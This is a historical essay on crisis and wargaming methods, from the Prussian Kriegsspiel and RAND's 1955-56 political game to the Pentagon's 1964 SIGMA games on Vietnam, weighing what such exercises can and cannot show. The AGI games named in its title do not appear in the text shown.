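# Crisis games about artificial general intelligence, and the Cold War and pandemic exercises before them

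## What a crisis game is and where the method came from

A crisis game is an exercise in which people play the roles of governments, companies or other organisations in an invented emergency and decide how to respond. Armies have played such games for two centuries. Defence analysts applied the method to diplomacy in the political game that RAND, an American research institute, ran in 1955 and 1956, and later organisers used it for cyberattacks and epidemics. Since about 2019, researchers have also used it to study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. AI researchers disagree about that definition, including how to tell whether a system meets it.

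In 1964 the economist Thomas Schelling described an exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During the game, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel within reach as people had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which jets can burn. Edward Parson (1996) retells the story in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* to illustrate what he and Schelling saw as the main benefit of gaming, a longer list of "things you would never have thought of".

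The Iran exercise was a wargame in the broad sense, an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and those decisions change what happens next. In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla defines a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which events and the decisions of players on opposing sides affect each other. Robert Rubel adopts this widely used definition in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). In a political-military game, the teams stand for governments, and diplomacy and threats matter as much as combat. A tabletop exercise is looser. Participants sit around a table and respond, in assigned roles, to a scenario as it unfolds.

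A control team runs the game. It supplies information and decides what follows from each move, which is called adjudication and may be done by fixed rules, dice or judgment. It may also give the players an inject, a new piece of scenario information such as a report that an army has mobilised. In a free-play design the players' moves determine the course of events, while in a scripted scenario the organisers fix the events beforehand and every group meets the same ones. A run is one playing of a game with one group. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which describes what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it. Some go on to backcasting, which means starting from an imagined crisis and asking what people could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. Some draft a playbook, a response plan for officials to have ready before a crisis.

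Taken strictly, Perla's definition excludes many exercises that are called games. If the script stays the same whatever the players decide, their decisions do not affect events, and the exercise is a structured discussion. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, reports that insiders call a discussion presented as a game a BOGSAT, short for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". He thinks that if an organiser comes away with only what people said, the results should not carry the same weight as results from a game. That seems right about evidence, though a discussion can still be worth holding.

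### Game theory, computer simulation and scenario writing

Game theory, despite its name, is a different activity from crisis gaming. It is the mathematics of strategic choice. The analyst lists the players, the options open to each and the payoff to each from every combination of options, then works out what each should do given what the others may do. The options must be listed before this analysis can begin, whereas players in a crisis game can add new ones during play, as somebody did with the extra fuel in the Iran exercise. In *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, William Schwabe (1994) contrasts gaming with other techniques of analysis, writing that "gaming is not a solution method" and that a good game gives people a better understanding of the problem.

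A computer simulation calculates outcomes without any human decisions during the run. An analyst can run it thousands of times and study the spread of results, whereas organisers run most wargames only once. Players may use a computer during a wargame, for instance to look up the result of a missile attack, but Rubel insists that a wargame needs human players, so a program alone is not one.

A scenario author who writes both sides' moves knows each side's moves while writing the other's, and has no opponent. In a game, surprises arise because separate teams decide without knowing what the others are planning, and the outcome comes from all their decisions together. Parson lists both features among the usual marks of a game.

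Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley, who wrote a 1991 dissertation on wargaming, that helps show which tool suits which problem. Hanley sorted problems by what the person facing them does not know. In the easiest case, everything relevant is known and an engineer can calculate the answer. In the next, the odds are known, as with the chance that a submarine is in a particular patch of ocean, or a battle whose result varies in a way that dice can imitate. In what Hanley called strategic indeterminacy, everyone knows the starting position but two or more players choose independently. Game theory is suited to these problems. In structural indeterminacy, which is harder still, people understand so little of the problem, including what the other side believes and values, that they cannot state it in any of the simpler forms. Hanley saw wargaming as a weakly structured tool for weakly structured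 problems. Rubel concludes that the knowledge it yields is weakly structured too. It can indicate possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but somebody still has to judge whether they hold outside the game.

### The map, the dice and the umpire

The modern method began in Prussia, where King Frederick William III sponsored a game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz in 1812. It already had most of the elements of a present-day crisis game. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes a huge board of terrain squares that players could rearrange, with pieces for infantry, cavalry and artillery. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms. An umpire told each team its position, forces and objective, and the teams gave him written orders each turn. He applied the rules with some discretion and could forbid an unrealistic move. Everyone discussed the decisions afterwards.

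Reisswitz's son, a young officer also named Georg, replaced the board with a topographical map in 1824 and added dice. A table converted each throw into losses based on the number and type of troops, the range and the terrain. According to Heinemann (2024), a team of umpires withheld information about each side from the other. The younger Reisswitz cited test firings as the source of his numbers, which set a precedent for later designers, although *Kriegsspieler of the Month* (2022) says he may have miscalculated some of the figures or made them up.

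He demonstrated it to senior generals that year. Karl von Müffling, who headed the general staff, called it "a school for war" rather than a game. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019) reports that within weeks Müffling had obtained a royal edict ordering every regiment to have a set and play regularly in winter. The regiments were less keen. Schuurman describes one commander who stored the set away, treasuring it almost as much as the regimental flag, and a game in the same regiment that ended in a drunken brawl, after which nobody there played again. Professional gaming became firmly established only around 1860, and it spread quickly after Prussia's victories in the wars of 1864 to 1871.

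By then officers who had seen combat were complaining about the tables. Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the war with France, gave an example in 1873. Three platoons attack two well-dug-in platoons across open ground. The attackers lose a third of their men on the way, so they arrive with equal numbers, and under the old rules they still have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, since real troops would have lost heart long before losing a third of their men. He proposed that the umpire assess the troops' condition after each round of the fight and adjust the odds to match. This was more realistic but, as Schuurman points out, almost certainly slower, and slowness was the players' other complaint.

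In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a former head of the general staff's intelligence section, dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules from the wargame. He borrowed the idea from staff rides, in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. The umpire decided the result of each clash as he saw fit and had to give his reasons at the end. Officers came to call the older form the rigid wargame and Verdy's the free wargame. The free form needed a very good umpire, so some writers recommended it for the general staff and the rigid form for the regiments. The free form also reached the United States, where the officer Farrand Sayre urged his countrymen to adopt it. He argued that even the Germans had found the rigid game too tiresome, and that Americans were less patient.

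The choice between rigid and free adjudication determines what analysts can infer from a game's result. In a rigid game, Rubel argues, the rules and the players' decisions together produce the outcome, so if the tables describe combat well, an analyst can reason back from the outcome to its causes. But dice can produce misleading results. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, a one-in-five chance. It hit about five times in a row and crippled a much larger Blue fleet. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player protested. The chance of five such rolls in a row is about three in ten thousand, and when people play a game only once, they have no other runs to show how unlikely the result was.

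A free game avoids freak dice rolls but lets the umpire's purposes influence the results. Rubel describes control teams that decide beforehand what situation must arise by a certain move, then work backwards to battle results that would produce it. Players in such a game may still find a flaw in a plan, but nobody can learn from it who would win. This is a problem for games about diplomacy, which have little alternative to free adjudication. Reisswitz could at least draw on test firings, but no one can run repeated trials of how a government responds to an ultimatum.

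### The Naval War College's games against Japan

In the United States, the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, adopted the method and kept using it. William McCarty Little, a naval lieutenant who had to retire because of failing sight, volunteered there until the college appointed him to the faculty in 1887. He developed its two-sided games and, according to *Trends in Modern War Gaming*, stayed until 1915.

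Between the world wars, the college's students and staff repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Many naval officers then favoured sailing straight from Pearl Harbor to relieve the Philippines. Rubel writes that the games repeatedly pointed to the folly of this plan and the need to take bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands first. Supporters of the direct route nonetheless prevailed until the mid-1930s. Rubel calls such unwelcome results "whispers" and thinks they are often the most valuable thing a game produces.

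Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war, later said that officers at Newport had played it through so often and in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks towards the end. Defenders of wargaming often repeat this remark. It is better evidence that the games made a wide range of events familiar to the people who would have to deal with them than that the games showed foresight. Officers who play a war in a great many versions will meet most of what later happens, along with much that never does, and in 1930 they could not tell which events would happen.

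### Four purposes

Besides building that kind of familiarity, organisers may use a game to train people in a procedure, teach them how a type of problem behaves, explore a problem that nobody yet understands, or test a plan. A game that succeeds at one of these can give worthless results for another, because each purpose requires the game to have different properties.

Training depends least on the scenario. Rubel mentions a homeland security game in which a state's emergency agency learned that federal help would not come unless it made a formal request. That lesson holds whatever disaster the organisers invented, but it would have been wrong if they had misstated the federal rules. Meckel worried about this kind of error when young officers learned from faulty tables how to attack.

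Organisers can steer a game more freely when its purpose is education. If students need to face a cut supply line by the third move, the control team can make that happen, and the students may learn a good deal. But because the control team imposed the cut, an analyst can't use it to judge whether the supply plan was sound.

A game that tests a plan needs almost the opposite conditions. The opponent must be free to do his worst, the adjudication must not favour the sponsor, and the sponsor must be willing to accept an unfavourable result. In 2000 the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put its Blue players on the brink of a war in which slow decisions would mean catastrophic losses. A few members of the control team played the national leadership, and under pressure from the game's directors they made quick, aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the official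 report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the leadership's part was so unrealistic that it invalidated this conclusion, since a real president might have taken longer to decide.

The Japanese fleet's game before the battle of Midway in 1942 is notorious. Parson repeats a charge that the organisers rigged it to mislead their superiors. In the best-known incident, umpires brought back a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel thinks they were right to do so, because high-level bombers seldom hit ships and the dice had given them a very improbable success. But he faults the planners for their response when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during the raid on Midway. They dropped the question without even ordering wider searches, because time was short and they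 wanted to keep their plan.

Parson argues for using games to explore poorly understood problems, a purpose he settled on by ruling out others. The blog post *Parson* (2007) summarises his 1996 book chapter, "What Can You Learn from a Game?". In the chapter, he judged games unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games could teach decision makers the essence of a policy problem. To do so, designers must already have insights that are true, important and lasting, and that are not outweighed by the practical knowledge of the people they are teaching. Designers can seldom claim such insights about a new problem. He thought games had so far been most valuable for prompting creative thought, and he saw promise in a rarer use, combining technical knowledge of a problem with its politics and economics.

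Parson's paper on environmental problems explains how an exploratory game should work. Participants may question the scenario and the rules, and everyone also observes how they make decisions. The game needs both, because it would be only a committee if nobody observed the participants, and only a psychology experiment if they couldn't question the design. The organisers set the problem at some distance from the participants' real jobs, usually in the future, so that participants rely less on their usual ways of thinking. In a long, critical debriefing afterwards, people discuss why things happened and whether they would happen in reality. In a 1990 British simulation of a planned internal market for health care, the new purchasers ran short of money and pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. The participants had found a flaw that the reformers could deal with in advance by negotiating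 measures of quality.

Parson does not think such games can predict anything or test a hypothesis. Each is a tiny sample of a complicated event, designers can bias it without meaning to, and the experience is so vivid that people can become overconfident about what they learned. He had tried the method in a three-day test run on climate policy in July 1995, which he wrote up in *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (1996). He conceded that the few environmental games so far had been costly and their insights modest. Some insights are also much easier to check than others. After the Iran exercise, anyone who doubted the planner could have looked up how much kerosene there was in Tehran, but they could not have checked a conclusion that Moscow would back down if Washington moved troops, had the players reached one.

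## RAND's political game of 1955 and 1956

Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier worked in the Social Science Division of RAND, whose research the US Air Force paid for. In 1954 Goldhamer proposed a game in which diplomacy would matter as much as fighting, and the division played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) described the procedure for outsiders, some of whom were already copying it.

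Others had run political games before RAND. Lincoln Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, reports that in the early 1930s the German armed forces' academy began holding yearly games on combined military and political problems, in which politicians, businessmen and propaganda officials played alongside the officers. In one game, players had to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. Bloomfield had also heard that in the summer of 1941 Japanese players gamed the attack on the United States and correctly guessed some of the proposals the American government later made. RAND's designers wrote down a procedure that others could follow, which they developed in opposition to a game their own colleagues had just built.

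### The mathematicians' game

RAND's mathematicians had their own Cold War Game, which John Emery (2021) reconstructs from the archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. Olaf Helmer, one of its designers, hoped to use it for prediction. He thought that if one player followed a fixed American strategy while the others imitated the reactions of other countries, analysts could infer that strategy's consequences from the outcome. Political experts could help set up the model, but Helmer did not want them using intuition once play began. A player was to be "something like an analogue computer", taking in the situation and giving out decisions.

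The game lasted two weeks. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could trade, form alliances, organise strikes and sabotage, acquire foreign bases and go to war. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb. In one class of attack, the target lost half its capital and 30 percent of both its population and its forces, and a quarter of its remaining workforce had to spend the next year on emergency service. If several attacks hit a country in the same year, the players applied only the worst result.

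In one early version, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing an invented Middle East then occupied both countries. The last round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

The social scientists thought the design ridiculous. Every player could see the others' boards, so there was little room for secrecy or bluff, and the one political scientist among the players complained that the rules allowed no real political action. Helmer answered that the game was full of threats, bribes, intrigues and subversion, and that he had never claimed it was realistic in detail. His critics' deeper objection was that the game still depended on human judgment, which the mathematicians had only hidden in the numbers, because somebody had to decide what a lost alliance or a ruined city was worth. Bloomfield similarly writes that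 RAND dropped numerical values from political games because they oversimplified the world and confused any assessment of the strategies.

That criticism is fair, but the numbers had an advantage over a referee's opinion. Another analyst could have changed a figure in the mathematicians' table and played again to see what difference it made.

### Teams, referees and Nature

Goldhamer and Speier's game relied again on the judgment of specialists. In the fourth run, teams of three played the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Goldhamer and Speier note that all the players had spent time in the country they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. Economists and physicists, including the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, stood by to answer technical questions.

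Under the written rules, which Emery reprints, the referees chose a government to make the first move. Its players wrote down a decision, dated it and handed it in. The referees could ask the players for their reasons and what they expected to happen next. The players also specified which other governments would learn of the move, but the referees could overrule them and leak all or part of it, or pass on a false version.

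Next the referees judged whether the move was feasible. The players represented their country's top executive and could do only what the country's laws and usual way of making decisions allowed that executive to do. They could dispute the referees' judgment, but if they lost they had to change the move or pass. The other teams then responded in an order that the referees set, and a team that wanted to do nothing might have to explain why. A conference between governments counted as a move, but players could consult informally at any time. The referees could also go back to an earlier date and try a different decision from there.

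A separate group, which Goldhamer called Nature, introduced events outside any government's control, such as a famine, a riot, a technical discovery or the death of an important person. Without Nature, he wrote, "reality would be reduced to government initiated action". Bloomfield adds the more practical purpose of stirring things up when play got slow. Nature's moves would now be called injects, and Nature and the referees together did the work of a control team.

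Most teams had to do what they thought their government would really do. The American team, however, could choose whatever strategy it judged best, regardless of the current administration's policy or domestic opinion, because the designers wanted to try out a range of American strategies against predictable opponents.

The opponents' predictability depended on who played them. The Soviet team in the fourth run consisted of a US diplomat and two RAND analysts, and the referees came from RAND and the State Department. When the referees accepted a Soviet move, the record therefore contained only the opinions of two groups of informed Americans about Moscow. Bloomfield thought this was perhaps the most serious obstacle to using games for prediction, since "culture-bound Americans" might not react as people from a very different society would. He suggested inviting foreign nationals to play their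 own governments, which was hardly possible with Soviet officials in 1956.

### The four runs

The first two runs, early in 1955, took only a few days each and served mainly to work out the rules. That summer, about a dozen RAND staff members spent half their time for four weeks on the third. Thirteen people from RAND and the State Department, including three senior foreign service officers, worked almost full time on the fourth, which lasted all of April 1956. The third run took about 24 person-weeks and the fourth more than a person-year, not counting the secretaries who took notes. The Ford Foundation paid for part of the work.

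The game was slow partly because Goldhamer wanted players to stop and argue about the questions that came up. He expected this discussion to yield many of the most useful results. In the early runs, the day's news kept interfering with the players' decisions, so the designers set later games slightly in the future.

In Emery's account, the Soviet team modernised its forces while following an outwardly peaceful policy, which divided its opponents more than a threat might have done. The NATO players began to doubt the whole plan for a war in Europe. They didn't want to pay for new weapons until somebody convinced them that the weapons and tactics made sense, and they grew more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill. The French team's changing governments and unreliable commitments exasperated the Americans. These quarrels led to an analysis of the conditions under which Washington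 might share nuclear weapons with its allies. Joseph Goldsen, one of the American players, reported that this analysis was among the game's most useful products.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four runs. W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 that the players had felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, acted just as cautiously themselves.

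According to RAND's abstract of the 1959 paper, Goldhamer and Speier discussed how gaming could educate the players, point to problems that needed research, and test a strategy before it was used. The claim about testing goes further than Goldhamer had gone in 1954, when he said he was not offering a quick and effective way to test cold-war strategies. His earlier position is easier to defend, because referees decided the consequences of the moves, as the umpire did in Verdy's free wargame.

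The fourth run anticipated some real events. Bloomfield mentions a small Soviet troop withdrawal from Germany, a split in NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, and the speed of Soviet technical progress. The Suez crisis divided the alliance in autumn 1956, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Bloomfield called these anticipations startling but still thought gaming's value for prediction was uncertain. His caution was justified because three successes, like Nimitz's remark about the Newport games, are weak evidence without a count of the misses.

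### MIT, Berlin and the Pentagon

RAND's mathematical strategists took little interest in the game, but others did. Speier, Goldhamer and Goldsen lectured on it at universities and military colleges, and one of the diplomats from the fourth run was so impressed that by 1958 the State Department was looking into using it for training. Davison took leave to teach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and ran a political game there, which caught the attention of Bloomfield, a political scientist who had worked at the State Department.

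Bloomfield wanted a shorter game, so in September 1958 he gathered senior scholars and officials for three days at Endicott House, a conference centre outside Boston, to play out a coup against the communist government of Poland. He expected the crisis to go to the United Nations, so there were ten teams, including groups representing Africa, Asia and Latin America. Players acting as foreign ministers walked between offices and held more negotiations in an afternoon than real ministers could. The organisers had wondered whether a dispute on the line between East and West would end in war within minutes, but it did not as long as the teams tried to act as their governments would.

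*The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a second game at Endicott House, Polex II, held in September 1960. It had only an American and a Soviet team, each of seven people, with no direct contact between them. In the scenario, rebels rose against a corrupt pro-Western government in a poor country. Moscow backed the rebels at once, and the government asked Washington for help. The teams planned and wrote their moves in four periods. After each period, a control team of two umpires and five consultants worked out the new situation.

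Bloomfield wanted to study how the two powers would use or withhold military force, but both teams kept avoiding a confrontation. So the umpires moved the clock forward thirty days overnight and told each side that its position had deteriorated so much that it had to consider sending troops. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire said they had only sped up what would have happened anyway in a longer game. That may be true, but the umpires had pushed the players towards fighting, so the players' avoidance of a clash for most of three days is better evidence of what they would have chosen. Bloomfield admitted that the umpires would have had much less freedom to do this if the teams had kept their contingency plans up to date.

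In September 1961, weeks after East Germany had begun to build the Wall, Schelling, the economist who told the story of the jet fuel in Tehran, ran political games about Berlin for Kennedy administration officials. Bloomfield's students at MIT had already played games about Berlin, which he remembered as interminable meetings of foreign ministers. Schelling's players were dealing with the crisis in their jobs, so they lacked the distance that RAND had gained by setting its later games in the future. During the 1960s the Joint War Games Agency, which worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made political-military games a regular activity in the Pentagon, including games about Vietnam.

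The method suited superpower confrontations well. As the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) points out, two governments mattered far more than all the others, so a control team could invent the others' actions. The stakes were high and the time short, so a few top leaders would decide, and a small team could plausibly stand in for them. Problems that involve many independent actors, or that ordinary officials settle over years, are much harder to simulate this way.

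### Three historians on the game

Daniel Bessner, Speier's biographer, traces the game to Speier's studies at Heidelberg during the Weimar Republic under the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who believed that students could learn political empathy and the skills of political action by immersing themselves in a situation. If Bessner is right, the game came out of a theory of teaching, which would help to explain a pattern Bloomfield had noticed by 1959. Many participants agreed that the clearest successes were in education, while the value for policy planning remained in dispute.

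Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, who has written a book about Herman Kahn, sees gaming as a substitute for experience of nuclear war. No officer or official had fought a war in which both sides had atomic weapons, so strategists had to invent the experience. This fits how the players talked about their games. But RAND's players never reached a nuclear war, so they experienced the diplomacy that comes before one, and could learn how it felt to be responsible for preventing such a war but nothing about how it would go.

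Emery argues that the social scientists' players held back from using the bomb because their game's realism engaged their emotions and, through these, their moral intuitions, though nobody in either game seems to have made an explicitly moral argument. In the mathematicians' game, mass death appeared as a percentage. Emery treats the two games as an early test of his idea, but concedes that nobody knows for certain why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use the bomb.

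The comparison is a weak test because the games differed in many ways. The political game had specialists and diplomats as players, secret moves and referees, while the other had open boards and fixed penalties. The feasibility rule could account for some of the restraint. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and a Soviet team would have had to convince the referees that Moscow might open with hydrogen bombs. The rule can't account for all of the restraint, since the Americans were free to choose their own strategy and held back too. Fear of retaliation is another possible reason, and Emery accepts that self-interest is at least as plausible a motive as ethics, though he thinks it cannot explain the difference between the two games. But a player who loses 30 percent of an imaginary population under a fixed rule has less to fear than one who doesn't know what the referees will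 decide.

The political scientist Reid Pauly provides better evidence in a study that Emery draws on. Pauly examined 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, and players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. They explained their reluctance mostly by citing deterrence, practicality and reputation, and seldom morality. Experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant than other players. About 65 percent of 77 participants in games at MIT described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Restraint and strong emotion were both common, but the players' stated reasons do not show that one caused the other.

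### Levine's objection and Schelling's reply

In 1964 Robert Levine, a RAND analyst, began an argument about such games with Schelling and another colleague, William Jones. They exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the questions were still relevant a generation later and had the papers reprinted as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Levine objected that games persuade people without proving anything. Players who spend three days in a simulated crisis come away with convictions about how such crises go, but they have seen only one sequence of events, which they and the control team made up. Schelling replied that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent in a game may do something that a planner working alone would never have thought of.

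There is plenty of evidence that the games persuaded players. Bloomfield once cast a fiercely anti-American foreign student as the US Secretary of State, and the student came out "chastened" and grudgingly admiring of the real one. After another MIT game, a graduate student who was a committed Democrat burst out that he sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, the Republican who then held the post. Participants in Polex II said that the game had changed their views on policy, and several who had doubted the value of gaming said it had won them over. None of this shows that the new opinions were better. Playing an official or facing an official's problems may teach people about constraints they had overlooked, or it may simply make them identify with the role, and the players can hardly tell which has happened.

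One Polex II participant listed the game's merits for Bloomfield but added that the problem was passing on the insights to anyone who had not been there. This supports Levine. Outsiders could check the point about kerosene in Tehran, but when a conclusion convinces only the people who took part, the experience of playing is probably much of the reason.

In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) described the criticism that free-form games, as analysts called the RAND type, are unscientific because nobody can replicate them and they yield no tangible research results. But they also faulted rigid games, which normally leave players no way to explore possibilities the designer did not include. This is the limit Schelling was talking about, since Helmer's players could choose only among the moves that Helmer and his colleagues had thought of.

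Schelling's point about lists is true by definition, but it does not by itself show that anybody needs a game. An idea that would never occur to one planner may be obvious to a colleague, and a meeting takes less time than a game that occupies thirteen people for a month. Bloomfield conceded that several people can work through a problem together around a conference table, but he thought the game added "the antagonistic will of another", someone who works from different assumptions and is trying to frustrate you. If he was right, the most important part of the design is the opposing team, which RAND's later Day After exercises did not have.

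His best example comes from 1958. Students in a game at MIT had French settlers and soldiers in Algeria rebel against their own government. The umpires doubted that this was plausible, but it then happened in real life. The game had produced an event that the experts running it would not have listed, just as Schelling said a game could. The example also shows a problem with Goldhamer and Speier's design. Their referees were supposed to strike out implausible moves, but a move that would never have occurred to them is likely to seem implausible.

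Still, the students had not proved that a rebellion was coming, and a French specialist might have thought of it without a game. To find out what the games were adding, Bloomfield suggested giving the same problem to several games at once, to planners around a table, and to "one mad genius in a closet". After Polex II he planned to have another research organisation replay the game's crisis, preferably alongside a round-table discussion of the same problem. Counting the contingencies that each method turned up and the others missed would have fairly tested Schelling's claim. It would not have answered Levine, because a government with a longer list of possible events still would not know which of them to expect.

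## Two Pentagon games: Vietnam in 1964 and nuclear war in 1983

In 1964 the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran two games in which American bombing failed to make North Vietnam abandon the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. The bombing led to a ground war that the Americans could not keep small. Within a year the Johnson administration tried the same policy in reality, although several of its senior officials had taken part in the games.

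The games belonged to a series called SIGMA. In a talk recorded in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), Jacob Ganz counts ten of them between 1962 and 1967. The first was about Laos, but its players escalated into Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes that game's red team, which played the communist side. "Our objective was to win even though it might take years," the team explained, whereas the American side, Blue, had seemed to want only to avoid losing. The organisers concluded that American troops sent into such a situation would be there for some time.

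### SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64

By the spring of 1964 the government of South Vietnam was losing ground. Its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had died in a coup the previous November, three weeks before John F. Kennedy was assassinated. In March, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised the new president, Lyndon Johnson, not to bomb the North yet, but ordered preparations that would allow air strikes at thirty days' notice.

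SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April. According to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964), the game was meant to test the strategies the United States was then considering. It had three teams of about fifteen people each. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played communist China. The game had two moves and free adjudication.

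Each side had a senior policy team, which decided the broad line, and a working team of less senior officials, which did the detailed planning. This let the organisers recruit people who could not leave their departments for days. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent out invitations in March. Richard Helms replied for the CIA in a letter filed as *War Games* (1964). He told Taylor that the agency's director, John McCone, expected to join him on the "Blue Senior Policy Team", and listed other CIA people for the remaining teams. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, accepted for the White House in a letter to Taylor of 23 March 1964, and put his aide Michael Forrestal on the Chinese team.

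The second game, SIGMA II-64, followed in September and had only Blue and Red teams. W. Y. Smith had suggested the middle of the month in a memorandum to Bundy, who agreed to play. By then General Earle Wheeler had succeeded Taylor as chairman. A CIA memorandum about Wheeler's invitation, *Chairman, JCS, Letter of 1 August 1964* (1964), mentions senior policy teams for both Blue and Red. McCone again accepted a place on Blue's senior team. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the air force and strongly favored bombing, also played in the series.

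The teams submitted their moves in writing, as in RAND's political game. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined time and ended with everyone discussing what had happened. In one discussion somebody, probably LeMay, said the United States should bomb North Vietnam into the Stone Age.

Blue relied on air power throughout the series. It bombed North Vietnam, and to some extent Laos and Cambodia, hoping to destroy important targets and wear down the Viet Cong's morale until the government in Hanoi gave way. Red accepted the damage and kept up the pressure in the South. It could also use the bombing politically. In one scenario, Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, went to the United Nations with photographs of injured civilians, some of them possibly fake, and Blue had to decide whether to answer him.

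Schneider and Ganz quote the game director's conclusion in 1964 that the North could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" from the air and from commando raids while it continued the war in the South. But he was referring to what South Vietnam could deliver at the time, so someone who favored a much heavier American campaign could still agree with him. The evidence against bombing is that Blue's own campaigns failed from one game to the next, under different scenarios and with different players. In 1966, with the real bombing well under way, Blue and the control team were still arguing about whether and when it would bring Hanoi to negotiate.

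The report on SIGMA I-64 also warned that the policy would need strong backing from Congress and the public. It predicted moral and legal objections to an undeclared war, and difficulty establishing how far outside communist powers were involved. The control team returned to the subject in 1966 because it thought the American players were underestimating public opinion.

### How good was the forecast?

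Ganz calls the games' accuracy "almost clairvoyant". In the games, a major bombing campaign started in the early spring of 1965, and the real one, Operation Rolling Thunder, began on 2 March. American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February in the games and on 8 March in reality. The games also had more than 500,000 American troops eventually going to Vietnam, amid large protests at home.

The match in dates is less impressive than it looks. According to the New York Times's summary of the Pentagon Papers, the Pentagon's secret history of the war, the administration had begun planning for open war in the spring of 1964. The players therefore knew which options were being considered, and some of them later helped to choose among them. When officials act out a plan and then carry it out, the game and the war will naturally begin similarly. Da Nang was an obvious place to land, and in a game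 set a few months ahead, the landing would fall in roughly the right season.

Hanoi endured the bombing in the games, as it later did in reality. This was the part of the forecast that deserved attention in 1964, because Washington did not control the enemy's response. Even so, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, told an audience that they should not judge a game by whether it predicted the future (Hoover Institution, 2024). The SIGMA games are famous partly because they turned out to be right. In 1985, the headline of a Los Angeles Times article by Norman Kempster already called the 1964 game "an accurate forecast of failure in Vietnam".

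### Why policy did not follow

One explanation is that the administration ignored the warning. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara's desk. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara also disliked the findings and dismissed the games as biased or useless. One complaint was that the design gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought it put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

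But the findings did reach officials just below the president. McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks on the North when a recent wargame had shown that such attacks did not work. Officials also cited the games in high-level discussions between the State Department and the National Security Council. Ball had a result he could use to argue his case to others, which Levine thought a game could not supply, but it did not persuade Rusk or the president.

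The games were only one of several warnings. The intelligence agencies had told the administration that bombing would not stop Hanoi from supporting the Viet Cong. *The US Decision to Go Big*, Ford's history of the CIA's estimates, describes policymakers' enthusiasm for bombing and concludes that nobody had been listening to the analysts. RAND researchers interviewed nearly 150 captured or defecting Viet Cong and found highly motivated fighters who saw the Americans as successors to the French colonial rulers. Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, said at the Hoover event that the researchers reported this to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, who answered that if it was true, the United States was fighting on the wrong side.

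Two other speakers gave reasons why such warnings had so little effect. H. R. McMaster blamed the way Johnson made decisions. The president distrusted the advisers he had inherited from Kennedy and settled much of the policy at Tuesday lunches with a small group that McNamara dominated. The armed services disagreed about how to fight, and Johnson often received a diluted compromise. McMaster also said the real debate was far more complicated than whether to bomb. Mark Moyar argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful but went ahead because he thought losing South Vietnam would be worse, since other Asian countries would then fall to communism one after another.

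Moyar's point exposes a gap in the games, which never tested what would happen if the United States stayed out or withdrew, because Blue chose to bomb every time. The officials learned that bombing was likely to go badly, but not how it compared with those alternatives. Someone who already believed that defeat would be a disaster could accept the result and conclude only that the United States would need more troops.

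LeMay's complaint also had some merit. Under free adjudication, the control team decided how much damage Hanoi could withstand, and a team with more faith in bombers would have decided differently. The control team's judgment was credible because the intelligence estimates and the prisoner interviews supported it, but officials who had already discounted those sources had no particular reason to believe the game.

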